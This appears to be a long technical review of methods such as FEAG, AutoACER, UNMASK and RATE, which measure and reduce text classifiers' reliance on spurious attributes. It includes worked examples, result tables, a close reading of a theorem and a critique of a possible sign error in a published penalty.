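*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) introduces a closely related method, Feature Effect Augmentation (FEAG). Sharma also co-created AutoACER. The paper includes the same kind of squared penalty, with the correct sign, but its experiments use a version that Bansal and Sharma found easier to optimise. This version adds the rewritten texts to the training data and changes some of their labels to reflect the estimated effect.

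For example, take 1,000 film reviews without a high score such as "8/10" in the text, of which 600 are negative. If adding a high score has an estimated effect of 0.3, the rewritten reviews should be positive 30 percentage points more often. FEAG keeps all 400 positive labels and changes a random half (0.3/0.6) of the negative labels to positive. The rewritten set has 700 positive reviews, or 70% instead of 40%. If the estimated effect is zero, no labels change, and the method is ordinary counterfactual augmentation. The added texts count a tenth as much as the originals in the loss.

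Bansal and Sharma's case against always training for invariance starts with reviews that include a numerical score. A score of 8/10 shouldn't override clearly negative words, but it is a helpful clue when the words are ambiguous. Suppose a fifth of the reviews are ambiguous and the score matches the label in 75% of those. An invariant classifier ignores the score, so it has to guess and gets only half of the ambiguous reviews right. A classifier that follows the score gets 75% of them right, which adds 5 percentage points to its overall accuracy.

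FEAG does not quite carry out this idea, because it chooses at random which labels to change. A scathing review with "8/10" added is as likely to receive a positive label as an ambiguous review with the same addition. AutoACER has a similar limitation, since it compares every pair with the same average effect.

Bansal and Sharma tested FEAG on three datasets:

- Artificial word: 7,000 training comments from CivilComments, each beginning with "Treated" or "Untreated". They changed the labels so that the word had a true effect of 0.5.
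- "Kill": 5,000 training comments from the same source, chosen so that the word "kill" had a stronger association with toxicity. Its estimated effect was 0.16.
- Film scores: 1,354 training reviews from the film website IMDB that contained a score. They replaced scores of 7 to 9 with the word "Treated" and deleted scores of 2 to 4. The estimated effect was 0.53.

The table gives total accuracy first and average group accuracy second, both in per cent. Average group accuracy weights the four combinations of label and attribute equally. All the classifiers are based on BERT.

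| Training method | Artificial word | "Kill" | Film scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8 / 51.0 | 79.4 / 65.2 | 89.0 / 56.3 |
| FEAG, effect set to zero | 87.0 / 52.0 | 78.9 / 65.9 | 89.3 / 68.0 |
| FEAG, estimated effect | 87.6 / 52.4 | 79.7 / 66.3 | 89.4 / 63.4 |
| Attribute deleted from the text | 82.8 / 61.2 | 78.4 / 66.0 | 78.7 / 76.8 |
| Group DRO | 66.0 / 59.7 | 73.2 / 67.1 | 82.3 / 73.4 |

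Using the estimated effect gave a higher total accuracy than using zero on all three datasets, and did so again when Bansal and Sharma repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a smaller model. The evidence is strongest for the "kill" dataset, where total accuracy was 0.8 points higher with BERT and 0.9 points higher with DistilBERT. These gains are about 3.6 and 5 times the standard error, although each is an average of only three runs.

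The other two datasets are weaker tests of matching, because a classifier can do well on them by using the attribute alone. With an effect of 0.5, the label agrees with the artificial word at least half the time, regardless of the rest of the comment. One variant of FEAG relied only on the word. It classified 87.9% of the comments correctly, more than any method in the table, but misclassified every comment where the word and label disagreed. Likewise, the film score alone predicts about 90% of the labels.

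Training to match the estimated effect gave higher average group accuracy than training to match an effect of zero in three of the six comparisons, and lower in the other three. Zero was clearly better on the film scores, by about 5 points with either model. Using the score when a review's words are ambiguous does not raise average group accuracy. A classifier that follows the score on those reviews gets 100% right where score and label agree and 0% right where they disagree, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. But following the score too closely on clear reviews lowers the average, so this measure is biased towards a smaller effect even when the true effect is large.

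(It is also uncertain that the film score has an effect at all. Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that the causal graph for this dataset is unknown. If the labels record the reviewers' own verdicts, deleting a score from the text would not change them, and the score would be a useful clue with a causal effect of zero.)

### AutoACER against other methods

Kumar and colleagues compared AutoACER with ordinary training, Mouli and Ribeiro's method, Just Train Twice (JTT) and Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM). The results are from 2023, and the classifiers were small: BERT with 110 million parameters for tweets and comments, a network with three convolutional layers for images, and one trained layer on top of averaged word vectors for Syn-Text.

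The evaluation uses two measures. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the majority and minority groups. ΔProb is the change in predicted probability when an input's spurious attribute changes, so a classifier that is invariant to the attribute has a ΔProb of 0.

| Dataset | AutoACER's average group accuracy | AutoACER's ΔProb |
|---|---|---|
| Syn-Text, praise and blame hidden | Highest at every κ | Lowest, with IRM also low |
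| MNIST34 | Similar to the others, except JTT, which did worse | Much the lowest at every κ |
| Twitter-AAE | Similar to ordinary training, JTT and IRM; below Mouli and Ribeiro's method | Lowest |
| Civil-Comments | Similar to Mouli and Ribeiro's method; above ordinary training | Near 0, against at most about 0.10 for the others |

So AutoACER reliably reduced ΔProb, but it clearly improved accuracy over all the other methods only on Syn-Text.

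Some of the comparisons are less direct than they look. Mouli and Ribeiro's method found no spurious attribute in MNIST34, or in Syn-Text at high κ, so it trained an ordinary classifier. Its poor ΔProb in those cases reflects a failure to detect the attribute. That is a fair criticism of the whole method, but it doesn't show how well the method trains for invariance. IRM had little tuning, with only one penalty strength tried on MNIST34.

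JTT and IRM normally use knowledge of the spurious attribute to choose between trained models, which the first comparison did not allow. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which every method could use that knowledge, and found much the same pattern. But this time they chose the model with the highest sum of majority accuracy, minority accuracy and 1 − ΔProb. This rule favours a method designed to lower ΔProb, because a drop of 0.1 in ΔProb makes up for a loss of 10 percentage points in minority accuracy.

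The Syn-Text result is puzzling because the estimated effect of genre was badly wrong. At κ = 0.99, with praise and blame hidden, the Riesz estimate was 0.70. A classifier that matched it would have a ΔProb of about 0.7, and so would an ordinary classifier that had learned the association, which is 0.68. If AutoACER's ΔProb was clearly lower, its classifier did not match the estimate. The missing sign in the printed formula would explain this, because it pushes the difference towards zero whatever the estimate is. The lower ΔProb would still be useful to anyone who wants invariance to genre, but the experiment would not have tested matching.

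### When ΔProb and accuracy disagree

On the tweets, Mouli and Ribeiro's method had the best average group accuracy but a worse ΔProb than ordinary training. AutoACER had the lowest ΔProb but only ordinary accuracy. The two rankings can differ because accuracy depends on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, while ΔProb depends on how far the prediction moves when the tweet is rewritten. A rewrite that lowers the predicted probability of "happy" from 0.95 to 0.65 gives a ΔProb of 0.30 without changing the predicted label, whereas one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the label with a ΔProb of only 0.10.

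A classifier can therefore lower its ΔProb without making better decisions. For example, a classifier that relies only on dialect might predict 0.8 for AAE and 0.2 for SAE. Moving these predictions to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces ΔProb from 0.6 to 0.1 without changing any decisions. A classifier that always predicts 0.5 has a perfect ΔProb of 0, but it is useless because it can't tell the classes apart.

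The rewrites allow another way of lowering ΔProb, if the classifier can recognise GPT-3.5's style from its tidy punctuation or its hashtags. It could then make these predictions:

| Tweet | Predicted probability of "happy" |
|---|---|
| Real, AAE | 0.8 |
| The same tweet rewritten in SAE | 0.8 |
| Real, SAE | 0.2 |
| The same tweet rewritten in AAE | 0.2 |

A classifier can have a ΔProb of zero and still judge every real tweet by dialect. This could explain AutoACER's low ΔProb and ordinary accuracy on the tweets, but Kumar and colleagues did not test for it. This explanation is unlikely to apply to MNIST34, where the program makes the copies in the same way as the originals.

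ΔProb is also very close to what AutoACER minimises, since the penalty for a pair is the square of the change in its prediction when the target is zero. A low ΔProb on test examples shows that the training worked and that its result carries over to new pairs of the same kind, but not that the classifier would stay accurate if the correlation between dialect and mood actually changed. JTT and IRM are at a disadvantage on this measure because they aren't trained on the pairs. Average group accuracy is a more independent test because it uses only real examples. For the tweets, having people write the test pairs would also show whether a low ΔProb depends on the way GPT-3.5 writes.

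It is less clear why Mouli and Ribeiro's method gained accuracy on the tweets. Once it has identified dialect as spurious, it uses counterfactual augmentation, which doubles the training data. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the gain came from the additional training steps. The gain disappeared when they halved the set of original tweets before adding the rewrites, but it remained when they kept all the tweets and rewrites and trained on a random half of them in each round. Both versions used as many training steps as ordinary training, so the number of steps cannot explain the gain, but the greater variety of texts might.

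Adding AutoACER's penalty to the augmented training kept the gain in accuracy and gave a lower ΔProb than augmentation alone or ordinary training. For a task like the one with tweets, this combination is a better choice than AutoACER alone if dialect really is spurious.

### Later versions of the penalty

No independent replication of these comparisons on larger models appears to exist. Later work has instead studied related penalties that need no counterfactual pairs.

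*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) analyses a linear version in which the estimated effect sets the strength of the penalty instead of its target. The penalty for each penalised attribute is its squared coefficient divided by its squared estimated effect, so an estimate of 0.29 multiplies the squared coefficient by about 12, and an estimate of 0.03 multiplies it by about 1,100. Kumar and colleagues use a similar penalty in their theoretical analysis. The penalty keeps the classifier from relying on attributes with small estimates, but it pulls every penalised coefficient towards zero, including those of causal attributes. It therefore cannot make the classifier match a nonzero effect, which is the purpose of AutoACER's squared difference.

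*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026), a method for predicting outcomes such as those in medicine, penalises the classifier's reliance on features that a causal graph marks as non-causal. It measures reliance by multiplying a feature's value by the slope of the prediction with respect to that feature. A blood marker with a value of 2 and a slope of 0.1 would score 0.2. This measure is convenient when nobody can produce a realistic copy of a patient with one marker changed, but it is always zero when the feature's value is zero. If dialect were a feature coded 1 for AAE and 0 for SAE, SAE tweets would add nothing to the penalty, however much the prediction depended on dialect.

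## What errors in the estimates do to the classifier

The effect estimates used in training can be badly wrong. With praise and blame hidden, genre in Syn-Text has a true effect of zero but an estimated effect of up to 0.70, more than twice the effect of fruit or flower. Kumar and colleagues claim that AutoACER tolerates such errors. They offer a theorem, which they summarise as requiring only that the estimates be in the correct order, and experiments in which they trained classifiers on effects they knew to be false.

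### A theorem about the order of the estimates

Theorem 3.1 concerns a much simpler classifier than those in the experiments. It is linear, and training changes only its weights on a set of frozen features. The features are disentangled, meaning that each carries information about a single attribute, so the weight on the genre feature measures exactly how much the classifier relies on genre. The task loss rewards a wide margin.

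The penalty is simpler too:

penalty = Σ_i |w_i| / |TE_i|

Here w_i is the weight on attribute i and TE_i is its estimated effect. (If an attribute has several features, |w_i| is the length of its weight vector.) The smaller the estimated effect, the more the penalty discourages the classifier from relying on that attribute. Unlike the squared penalty in the experiments, this penalty doesn't give the classifier a target to match.

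The theorem compares two classifiers. The desired one has the widest margin possible without the spurious attributes. The other has the widest margin possible with all the attributes, and it puts some weight on the spurious ones. In both, the squared weights sum to 1. Otherwise, shrinking all of a classifier's weights would lower its penalty without changing its decisions.

The rival's margin is at least as wide, so the desired classifier can win only through a lower penalty. With one causal and one spurious attribute, the desired classifier has a causal weight of 1, and its penalty is lower if

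1 / |TE_causal| < w_causal / |TE_causal| + w_spurious / |TE_spurious|

where the weights on the right are the rival's. Rearranging gives

η × |TE_spurious| < |TE_causal|, with η = (1 − w_causal) / w_spurious

If this holds, a large enough penalty strength R outweighs any advantage in margin, which completes the proof for two attributes. For K causal and J spurious attributes, Kumar and colleagues use the fact that a harmonic mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. They arrive at a sufficient condition for every pair of a causal and a spurious attribute:

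(K/J) × η × |TE_spurious| < |TE_causal|

In this general version, the 1 in η becomes the desired classifier's weight on the causal attribute in question. (The condition comes from the derivation in the appendix. A remark in the main text puts the constant on the wrong side, next to the causal effect.)

Suppose the rival has a causal weight of 0.6 and a spurious weight of 0.8. Then η = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the spurious effect can be estimated at up to twice the causal one. If fruit or flower is the causal attribute, with an effect of 0.29, the limit for genre is 0.58. The Direct estimates for genre, with praise and blame hidden, were 0.49 at κ = 0.9 and 0.67 at κ = 0.99, and the Riesz estimate at κ = 0.9 was 0.58:

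| Estimate for genre | Penalty on the desired classifier | Penalty on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3.45 | 3.70 |
| 0.58 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| 0.67 | 3.45 | 3.26 |

An estimate of 0.49 therefore passes, 0.67 fails, and 0.58 is exactly on the limit. An estimate that passes narrowly also requires a stronger penalty. If the rival's margin were wider by 0.1, R would have to exceed about 0.4 with an estimate of 0.49, but only 0.007 with an estimate of 0.05.

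### Beating one rival

With an estimate of 0.49, the theorem's condition holds for the rival with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so the desired classifier is preferred to that rival. But a classifier that uses genre alone has a penalty of 1/0.49 = 2.04, against 3.45 for the desired classifier. A strong penalty would therefore select the classifier that relies entirely on the spurious attribute.

Kumar and colleagues prove a stronger claim, that the desired classifier has the lowest loss, but only for one causal and one spurious attribute. This claim requires the causal attribute to have the larger estimate, because η reaches its maximum of 1 for a classifier that uses the spurious attribute alone.

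With more attributes, even ranking the estimates in the correct order may not be enough. For example, if three causal attributes have estimated effects of 0.29 each and one spurious attribute has an estimate of 0.20, a desired classifier that spreads its weight equally over the causal attributes has three weights of 0.58 and a penalty of 5.97. A classifier that uses only the spurious attribute has a lower penalty of 5.00. The penalty favours concentrating weight on one attribute, which puts any classifier that needs several at a disadvantage.

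An error that shrinks all the estimates by the same factor does not affect the theorem's condition, which depends only on their ratio. For example, random errors in the labels shrink the effect of fruit or flower and the bias for genre by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

### Imposing false effects

Kumar and colleagues replaced the estimate for the spurious attribute with values from −1 to 1 in experiments on MNIST34, the tweets, and Syn-Text with praise and blame hidden. They used four values of κ and four penalty strengths for each dataset.

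On Syn-Text at κ = 0.99 with R = 10, average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy barely changed with the imposed effect, and both were higher than with ordinary training or Mouli and Ribeiro's method. ΔProb stayed near zero even with an imposed effect of 1. Kumar and colleagues call this "some form of self-correction" and suggest that the theorem may explain it.

The results on the other datasets are weaker evidence. On the tweets, accuracy was also nearly constant, but lower than with Mouli and Ribeiro's method. For MNIST34 at κ = 0.99, Kumar and colleagues plot average group accuracies on a scale from 0.49 to 0.52. No method did much better than chance there, so a constant accuracy means little.

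They also report that AutoACER performs equally well with all four versions of its estimates (Direct and Riesz, each with two rules for choosing the network). But they round the estimates before training. For genre in Syn-Text at κ = 0.99, the four estimates were 0.65, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.70, which all round to 0.7. At κ = 0.9, all four round to 0.5. The classifiers therefore had the same target in each of these cases, so similar performance would be expected.

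The theorem cannot explain the low ΔProb at an imposed effect of 1. At that value, genre would have a much larger effect than fruit or flower, so the order of the effects would be wrong, and the theorem's penalty would be smallest for using genre. The experiments also used the squared penalty, which treats the imposed effect of 1 as a target, so training should have pushed ΔProb towards 1.

The way Kumar and colleagues chose models for these tests may have contributed. They again used the rule that adds 1 − ΔProb to the two group accuracies. An untrained classifier that guesses at random and ignores genre would score 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. One that had learned to follow genre, with a ΔProb of 0.9, would score only 1 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.1. If training passed through an early stage with a low ΔProb, the rule would tend to pick a model from that stage. But this would not easily explain why AutoACER was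 more accurate than ordinary training on Syn-Text.

### A possible sign error

The missing sign in the printed penalty offers a simpler explanation, although Kumar and colleagues do not discuss it. Let d be the prediction with A = 1 minus the prediction with A = 0, and let t be the target. As printed, the penalty is (d − t)² for an original with A = 1 and (−d − t)² for one with A = 0. If both kinds are equally common, the average is

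½(d − t)² + ½(−d − t)² = d² + t²

The target only adds a constant, so it has no influence on training.

This changes which classifier wins. For Syn-Text at κ = 0.99, with a target of 1 for genre and R = 10, the dataset's probabilities imply these losses:

| Classifier | Task loss | Total loss, correct sign | Total loss, printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.95 for light genres and 0.05 for dark ones | 0.53 | 0.63 | 18.63 |
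| Uses only fruit or flower | 0.65 | 10.65 | 10.65 |

The classifier that relies on genre wins easily with the correct sign, but the one that ignores genre wins with the printed sign. Its margin would be the same if the target were 0 or −1, which matches the nearly constant results.

This kind of error would also suppress causal attributes. For the fruit-or-flower attribute, the target would be 0.3 after rounding, but the penalty would still be smallest at zero. A classifier that ignored both genre and fruit-or-flower would give every sentence the same label, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0. AutoACER had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, so its classifier must have used fruit-or-flower. The sign explanation therefore works best if the penalty in these tests covered only genre. A classifier that followed fruit-or-flower and ignored genre would have an average group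 accuracy of about 77% at κ = 0.99, compared with 50% for one that followed genre.

The experiment code would settle the question, but no official version appears to be public, and Kumar and colleagues' publication page does not link to one. A third-party program based on their method does not help, because it flags attributes with small estimated effects and its current estimator does not use counterfactual pairs.

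A new experiment could also test the explanation by imposing an effect of 1 and applying the penalty only to originals with A = 1. The printed formula has the correct sign for these originals, so ΔProb should rise towards 1. If it stayed near zero, the explanation would be wrong.

If the explanation is right, the estimates had no influence in these tests. The tests therefore show that training for invariance works well when the attribute is spurious, but not that AutoACER works well with bad estimates. The target does matter in Bansal and Sharma's related method, which gave clearly different results on the film scores when the target was zero than when it was the estimated effect.

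### The costs of the two mistakes

A wrong estimate can lead the classifier to keep using a spurious attribute or to suppress a causal one. Suppose words determine the label for 70% of texts, and a classifier gets all of those right. For the other 30%, it can only follow the attribute or guess. In the training data, the attribute agrees with the label in 90% of these texts. Following it gives an overall accuracy of 70 + 27 = 97%, and guessing gives 70 + 15 = 85%.

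If the attribute is spurious and the classifier keeps it, accuracy stays at 97% if the attribute's association with the label persists, falls to 85% if the association disappears, and falls to 73% if it reverses, so that the attribute agrees with the label in only 10% of the harder texts. Suppressing the attribute gives 85% accuracy in all three cases.

If the attribute is causal and its influence on the label is stable, suppressing it lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, whether or not the data changes.

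On accuracy alone, suppressing the attribute makes sense only if a reversal is likely enough. If one expects the association to reverse fully, keeping a spurious attribute and suppressing a causal one each lower accuracy by 12 points, so suppressing is better whenever the attribute is more likely spurious than causal. If one expects the association only to disappear, suppressing a spurious attribute doesn't improve accuracy, though it may improve fairness. With dialect as the attribute, the 85% accuracy would be an average of 100% for happy AAE and sad SAE tweets and 70% for sad AAE and happy SAE tweets.

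One cannot distinguish the two mistakes using ordinary validation data, because suppressing the attribute lowers validation accuracy from 97% to 85% whether the attribute is spurious or causal. Rebalancing the validation data does not help either, because discarding examples until the attribute agrees with the label half of the time makes a causal attribute as useless for prediction as a spurious one. The validation data have to come from a place or time where the association between the attribute and the label is naturally different.

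In some of Kumar and colleagues' tests, Mouli and Ribeiro's method made the more permanent mistake of classifying a causal attribute as spurious. With praise and blame hidden in Syn-Text, it classified fruit or flower as spurious at every κ when that was the only attribute listed. When genre was also listed, it classified both as spurious at low κ and only fruit or flower at high κ. The effect estimates for fruit or flower stayed between 0.25 and 0.34 at every κ, so a classifier trained to match them would have kept the attribute.

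AutoACER can suppress a causal attribute even when the estimate is exactly right, as with colour in MNIST34, whose average effect is zero.

Penalising the right attribute can also damage other features if the classifier's internal representation mixes them. In their work on probing classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that some methods for removing a concept from a representation could, in the worst case, destroy all the features the task needs. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming disentangled features.

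Suppressing a spurious attribute may do the classifier very little harm. *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels* reports that penalties derived from a causal graph make better use of limited data than the usual penalties, even when the data contain no shortcut. So the main reason for caution in suppressing an attribute is that it may be causal.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

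Nobody can correct for a confounder without any information about it, but one can calculate how much bias a confounder of a given strength would cause. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the simplest case, the confounder has two values and the same effect on the label at both values of the attribute. The bias is then

bias = δ × γ

Here δ is the difference in the confounder's frequency between the two values of the attribute, and γ is the confounder's effect on the probability of the label. For genre in Syn-Text at κ = 0.8, δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and γ is 0.69, which gives the same bias of 0.41 as before.

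In a real dataset, δ and γ are unknown, so the analyst has to argue for limits on them. Suppose the bias from δ and γ is the only error in the Riesz estimate of 0.17 for dialect at κ = 0.8. If neither δ nor γ can exceed 0.3, the bias is at most 0.09 and the true effect lies between 0.08 and 0.26, so dialect affects the label. If both could be as large as 0.5, the bias could reach 0.25 and the true effect could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.42, including zero.

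A more general version works with machine-learning estimators and confounders of any kind. It uses the same two functions as RieszNet, the label model g and the weights α. Let g and α be the ideal functions when the confounder is available, and g_s and α_s the ideal functions when it is not. The size of the bias is the absolute value of the average of

(g − g_s) × (α − α_s)

The bias from a confounder cannot exceed the root mean square of the change it makes to the predicted label, multiplied by the root mean square of the change it makes to the weights. A confounder can therefore cause a large bias only if it both improves the prediction of the label and changes the weights, which depend on how well one can predict the attribute.

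The numbers for genre at κ = 0.8 are:

| Genre | Hidden attribute | Share of sentences | g − g_s | α − α_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Praise | 0.4 | 0.138 | −0.75 |
| Light | Blame | 0.1 | −0.552 | 3 |
| Dark | Blame | 0.4 | −0.138 | 0.75 |
| Dark | Praise | 0.1 | 0.552 | −3 |

The root mean squares are 0.276 and 1.5, so the bias can be at most their product, 0.41. The actual bias equals this limit because g − g_s is the same multiple of α − α_s in every row. With most confounders, the two differences would be less closely related and the bias would be below the limit.

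To choose plausible limits, an analyst can use a recorded variable as a benchmark, leaving it out to see how much g and α change and assuming that no hidden confounder is stronger. When Kumar and colleagues removed praise and blame from Syn-Text, the Riesz estimate for genre at κ = 0.8 rose from 0.03 to 0.42. An analyst who had recorded a variable this strong would have good reason to worry about a hidden one. But the assumption can fail, because the strongest confounder may be unrecorded.

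A limit on the bias also limits the harm to a classifier that matches its target. If the bias is at most 0.09, the estimate for an attribute with no effect is at most 0.09 in size and rounds to at most 0.1. Changing the attribute then moves the prediction by at most 0.1, so only decisions with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 could flip. Rounding can add more error to larger estimates. For example, on the list of targets for tweets and comments, an estimate of 0.74 becomes 0.5.

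For the theorem, bias matters only if it could reverse the order of the effects. If the estimates are 0.29 for a causal attribute and 0.10 for a spurious one, a bias of up to 0.09 in each cannot reverse the order, because the causal effect would still be at least 0.20 and the spurious one at most 0.19. With Syn-Text's estimates of 0.29 and 0.42 and a possible bias of 0.41, either attribute could have the larger effect, so the classifier's designer would need other evidence before penalising either one.

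Sensitivity analysis does not cover the other errors in the estimates, such as those from too few minority examples or a badly trained network. It also depends on overlap, because the weights and the possible bias have no finite limit if the text reveals the attribute.

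## Finding unrecorded attributes and testing them on a trained model

An attribute can affect the true label, and it can also affect the output of a trained classifier. Take a filter that detects toxic comments. The effect of dialect on the label is how much human raters' verdicts would change if the comments were in another dialect. Its effect on the model is how much the filter's predictions would change. Either can be zero while the other is not:

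| | No effect on the model | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the label | The model correctly ignores the attribute | Harmful reliance |
| Effect on the label | The model misses a useful attribute | Legitimate use |

Only the top right cell represents harmful reliance, although a model can also rely too heavily on an attribute that it uses legitimately. If mentioning a religion raised the raters' probability of "toxic" by 0.05 and the filter's by 0.30, the filter would overstate the effect by 0.25. AutoACER's penalty targets this difference.

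The table works only if the label was made from the input. Using it for the chest scans would wrongly classify reliance on the cloudy patches as harmful.

An attribute's effect on the model is much easier to measure than its effect on the label. Anyone who can run the filter can give it two versions of a comment and subtract one prediction from the other. This requires no new labels, and a hidden confounder can't interfere because the experimenter sets the attribute. But someone still has to think of the attribute, and the two versions should differ only in that attribute.

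### Proposing patterns and removing them

*UNMASK* has a language model think of the attributes. Its main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negative word in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
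2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs the code if it doesn't. Near-duplicates are merged along the way.
3. The code runs on 5,000 examples to find patterns associated with a label. An association must appear in one part of the data and again in a part held back, with a correction for the number of tests. The ten best patterns go forward.
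4. A quick screen looks at examples where the pattern suggests the wrong label. If negative words usually go with contradiction, a classifier that relies on them will too often predict "contradiction" for pairs that have a negative word but do not contradict each other.
5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited pair without seeing the intended answer, and the edit counts only if the two agree.
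6. The classifier predicts the label of both versions. The pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after checking and merging. The language models cost about $10 for the whole run. Of the final ten patterns, the tests confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar network with more thorough pretraining. Here are four of them, with the average shifts for BERT. The odds ratio is the odds of the associated label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

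| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Shift (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negative word in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

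The result in the last row would be more fairly described as undecided, although *UNMASK* cites it as evidence that a classifier need not use even a strong association. The shift of −7.4 points is larger than the confirmed shift in the row above, but the test had only 27 examples. By the paper's own calculation, it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence. The 78 edited examples that moved BERT by 6.8 points hardly moved RoBERTa. Both networks had learned from the same data, so analyzing the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

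The shifts in the table may come partly from the editing rather than the pattern. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. If one edit in ten really changed the label, a classifier that ignored the pattern and judged every pair correctly could still show an average shift of about −10 points, enough to explain most of the shifts in the table. This estimate is pessimistic, because the five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely". Some edits also had little effect on RoBERTa, which suggests that editing alone does not always shift a classifier's output. Control edits that changed the wording but kept the pattern would help separate the two effects.

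The edits also tend to remove several patterns together. In one example, the edit to a hypothesis about temples in Nepal replaces "no one knows" with "is unknown" and makes a few other changes, which together remove four of the ten patterns. The whole shift then counts toward the figure for each of the four, so each figure is an upper limit on what that pattern contributes.

### The missing effect on the label

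*UNMASK* never estimates a pattern's effect on the label. It requests edits that keep the label and discards any that Qwen3-32B classifies as changing it. Among the remaining edits, any pattern's effect on the label is therefore zero by construction, except where Qwen3-32B misclassifies an edit.

On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed for both networks, and the largest shift, about −67 points for BERT, was for derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". People who rate comments for toxicity presumably respond to insults, so this pattern belongs in the bottom right cell of the table. If the edited comments are still just as hostile, the filter may be overreacting to these particular words. But the reviewer checked only five comments for each pattern, so the evidence is limited.

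In film reviews, the test gave the opposite result. The patterns there were words such as "brilliant" and "terrible". BERT exploited none of the five that could be tested on the SST-2 dataset and none of the eight on IMDB, and the average shifts were under 1 point. *UNMASK* presents this as the correct answer, since sentiment words are part of what the task measures. That seems right, but it does not mean that the classifier ignores them. To remove "terrible" from a review and keep the review negative, GPT-4o has to express the dislike in some other way, and the classifier evidently recognises that too. (The result comes from a single training run of one network.)

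One could measure both effects by dropping the instruction to keep the label and asking people to rate both versions of each comment. If removing insults lowered the share of comments that people call toxic by 50 points and the filter's average prediction by 67, the filter would be overreacting by 17 points. If the raters' verdicts did not change, all 67 points would be harmful reliance.

### Using the patterns in training

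Once a pattern is written as code, the code can sort training examples into the groups that many older remedies need. *UNMASK* tried several of these remedies.

For MNLI, one of the tests was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue and guessing is right about half the time. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. The method behind these gains combines the classifier with a simple model that uses only the patterns, so that the classifier benefits less from learning them. It also reweights the examples to balance the groups.

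For CivilComments, the measure was accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, formed from two labels and eight identities. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised BERT from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa from 55.7% to 72.1%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with the same technique and groups labelled by hand, so the automatic groups did about as well, even though the program was given no list of identities. Its patterns covered six of the eight identities, all but "male" and "female".

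It is less clear that testing the patterns on the classifier contributed to this. A stricter version of the test, which removed one pattern at a time, rejected one of the ten for BERT. Leaving that pattern out raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. RoBERTa did slightly better with all ten.

The search for patterns seems to matter more. When the groups came from the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, BERT reached only 64.8%, or 68.2% if the words first had to pass the same statistical checks. Without those checks, all ten words were insults, and none named an identity. But the ranking reversed under a different training method, which combined the classifier with a pattern-only model. The single words then gave 69.3% and the patterns from *UNMASK* gave 66.0%. For all eight identities, the patterns made the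 filter better at clearing harmless comments and worse at catching toxic ones.

### Rewriting twice

Reward models pose the same problem. Developers use their scores to train language models, so any attribute that a reward model wrongly favours will tend to spread to those models. *UNMASK* searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. In one part, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected, and in another, answers that named a Hogwarts house were more likely to be preferred. *UNMASK* did not test a reward model, so these findings are only associations in the data.

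*RATE* measures what affects a reward model's scores, and it rewrites each text twice to deal with some of the side effects of editing. In one example, a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of misspellings scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, also corrects the spelling. The score rises to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrites the result to begin with a vowel again, the score stays at −5.6.

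Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel has an effect of −2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, because both are spelled correctly.

The general argument is short. Suppose the score is a sum of two parts. One part depends on the attribute and on content that rewriting never changes. The other depends on things that rewriting may change, such as spelling. Let v be the spelling part for the original, r₁ for the first rewrite and r₂ for the second. If the original has the attribute, the two estimates are

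one rewrite: effect + v − r₁

two rewrites: effect + r₂ − r₁

If the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, r₁ and r₂ are equal on average and the error disappears. *RATE* proves that the estimate is then unbiased, but the proof also requires that the parts add up.

Three experiments tested the method on attributes whose effect was known, or at least known to be constant:

- Misspellings were added only to reviews that began with a vowel. As their number grew, the plain difference in average scores and the estimate from one rewrite both became more negative. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near the expected value of zero.
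- A sentiment classifier took the place of the reward model, and the attribute was the length of the review. The data ranged from no association between length and sentiment to a set in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain difference followed the association. One rewrite gave estimates near zero that drifted downwards, and two rewrites gave estimates near zero throughout.
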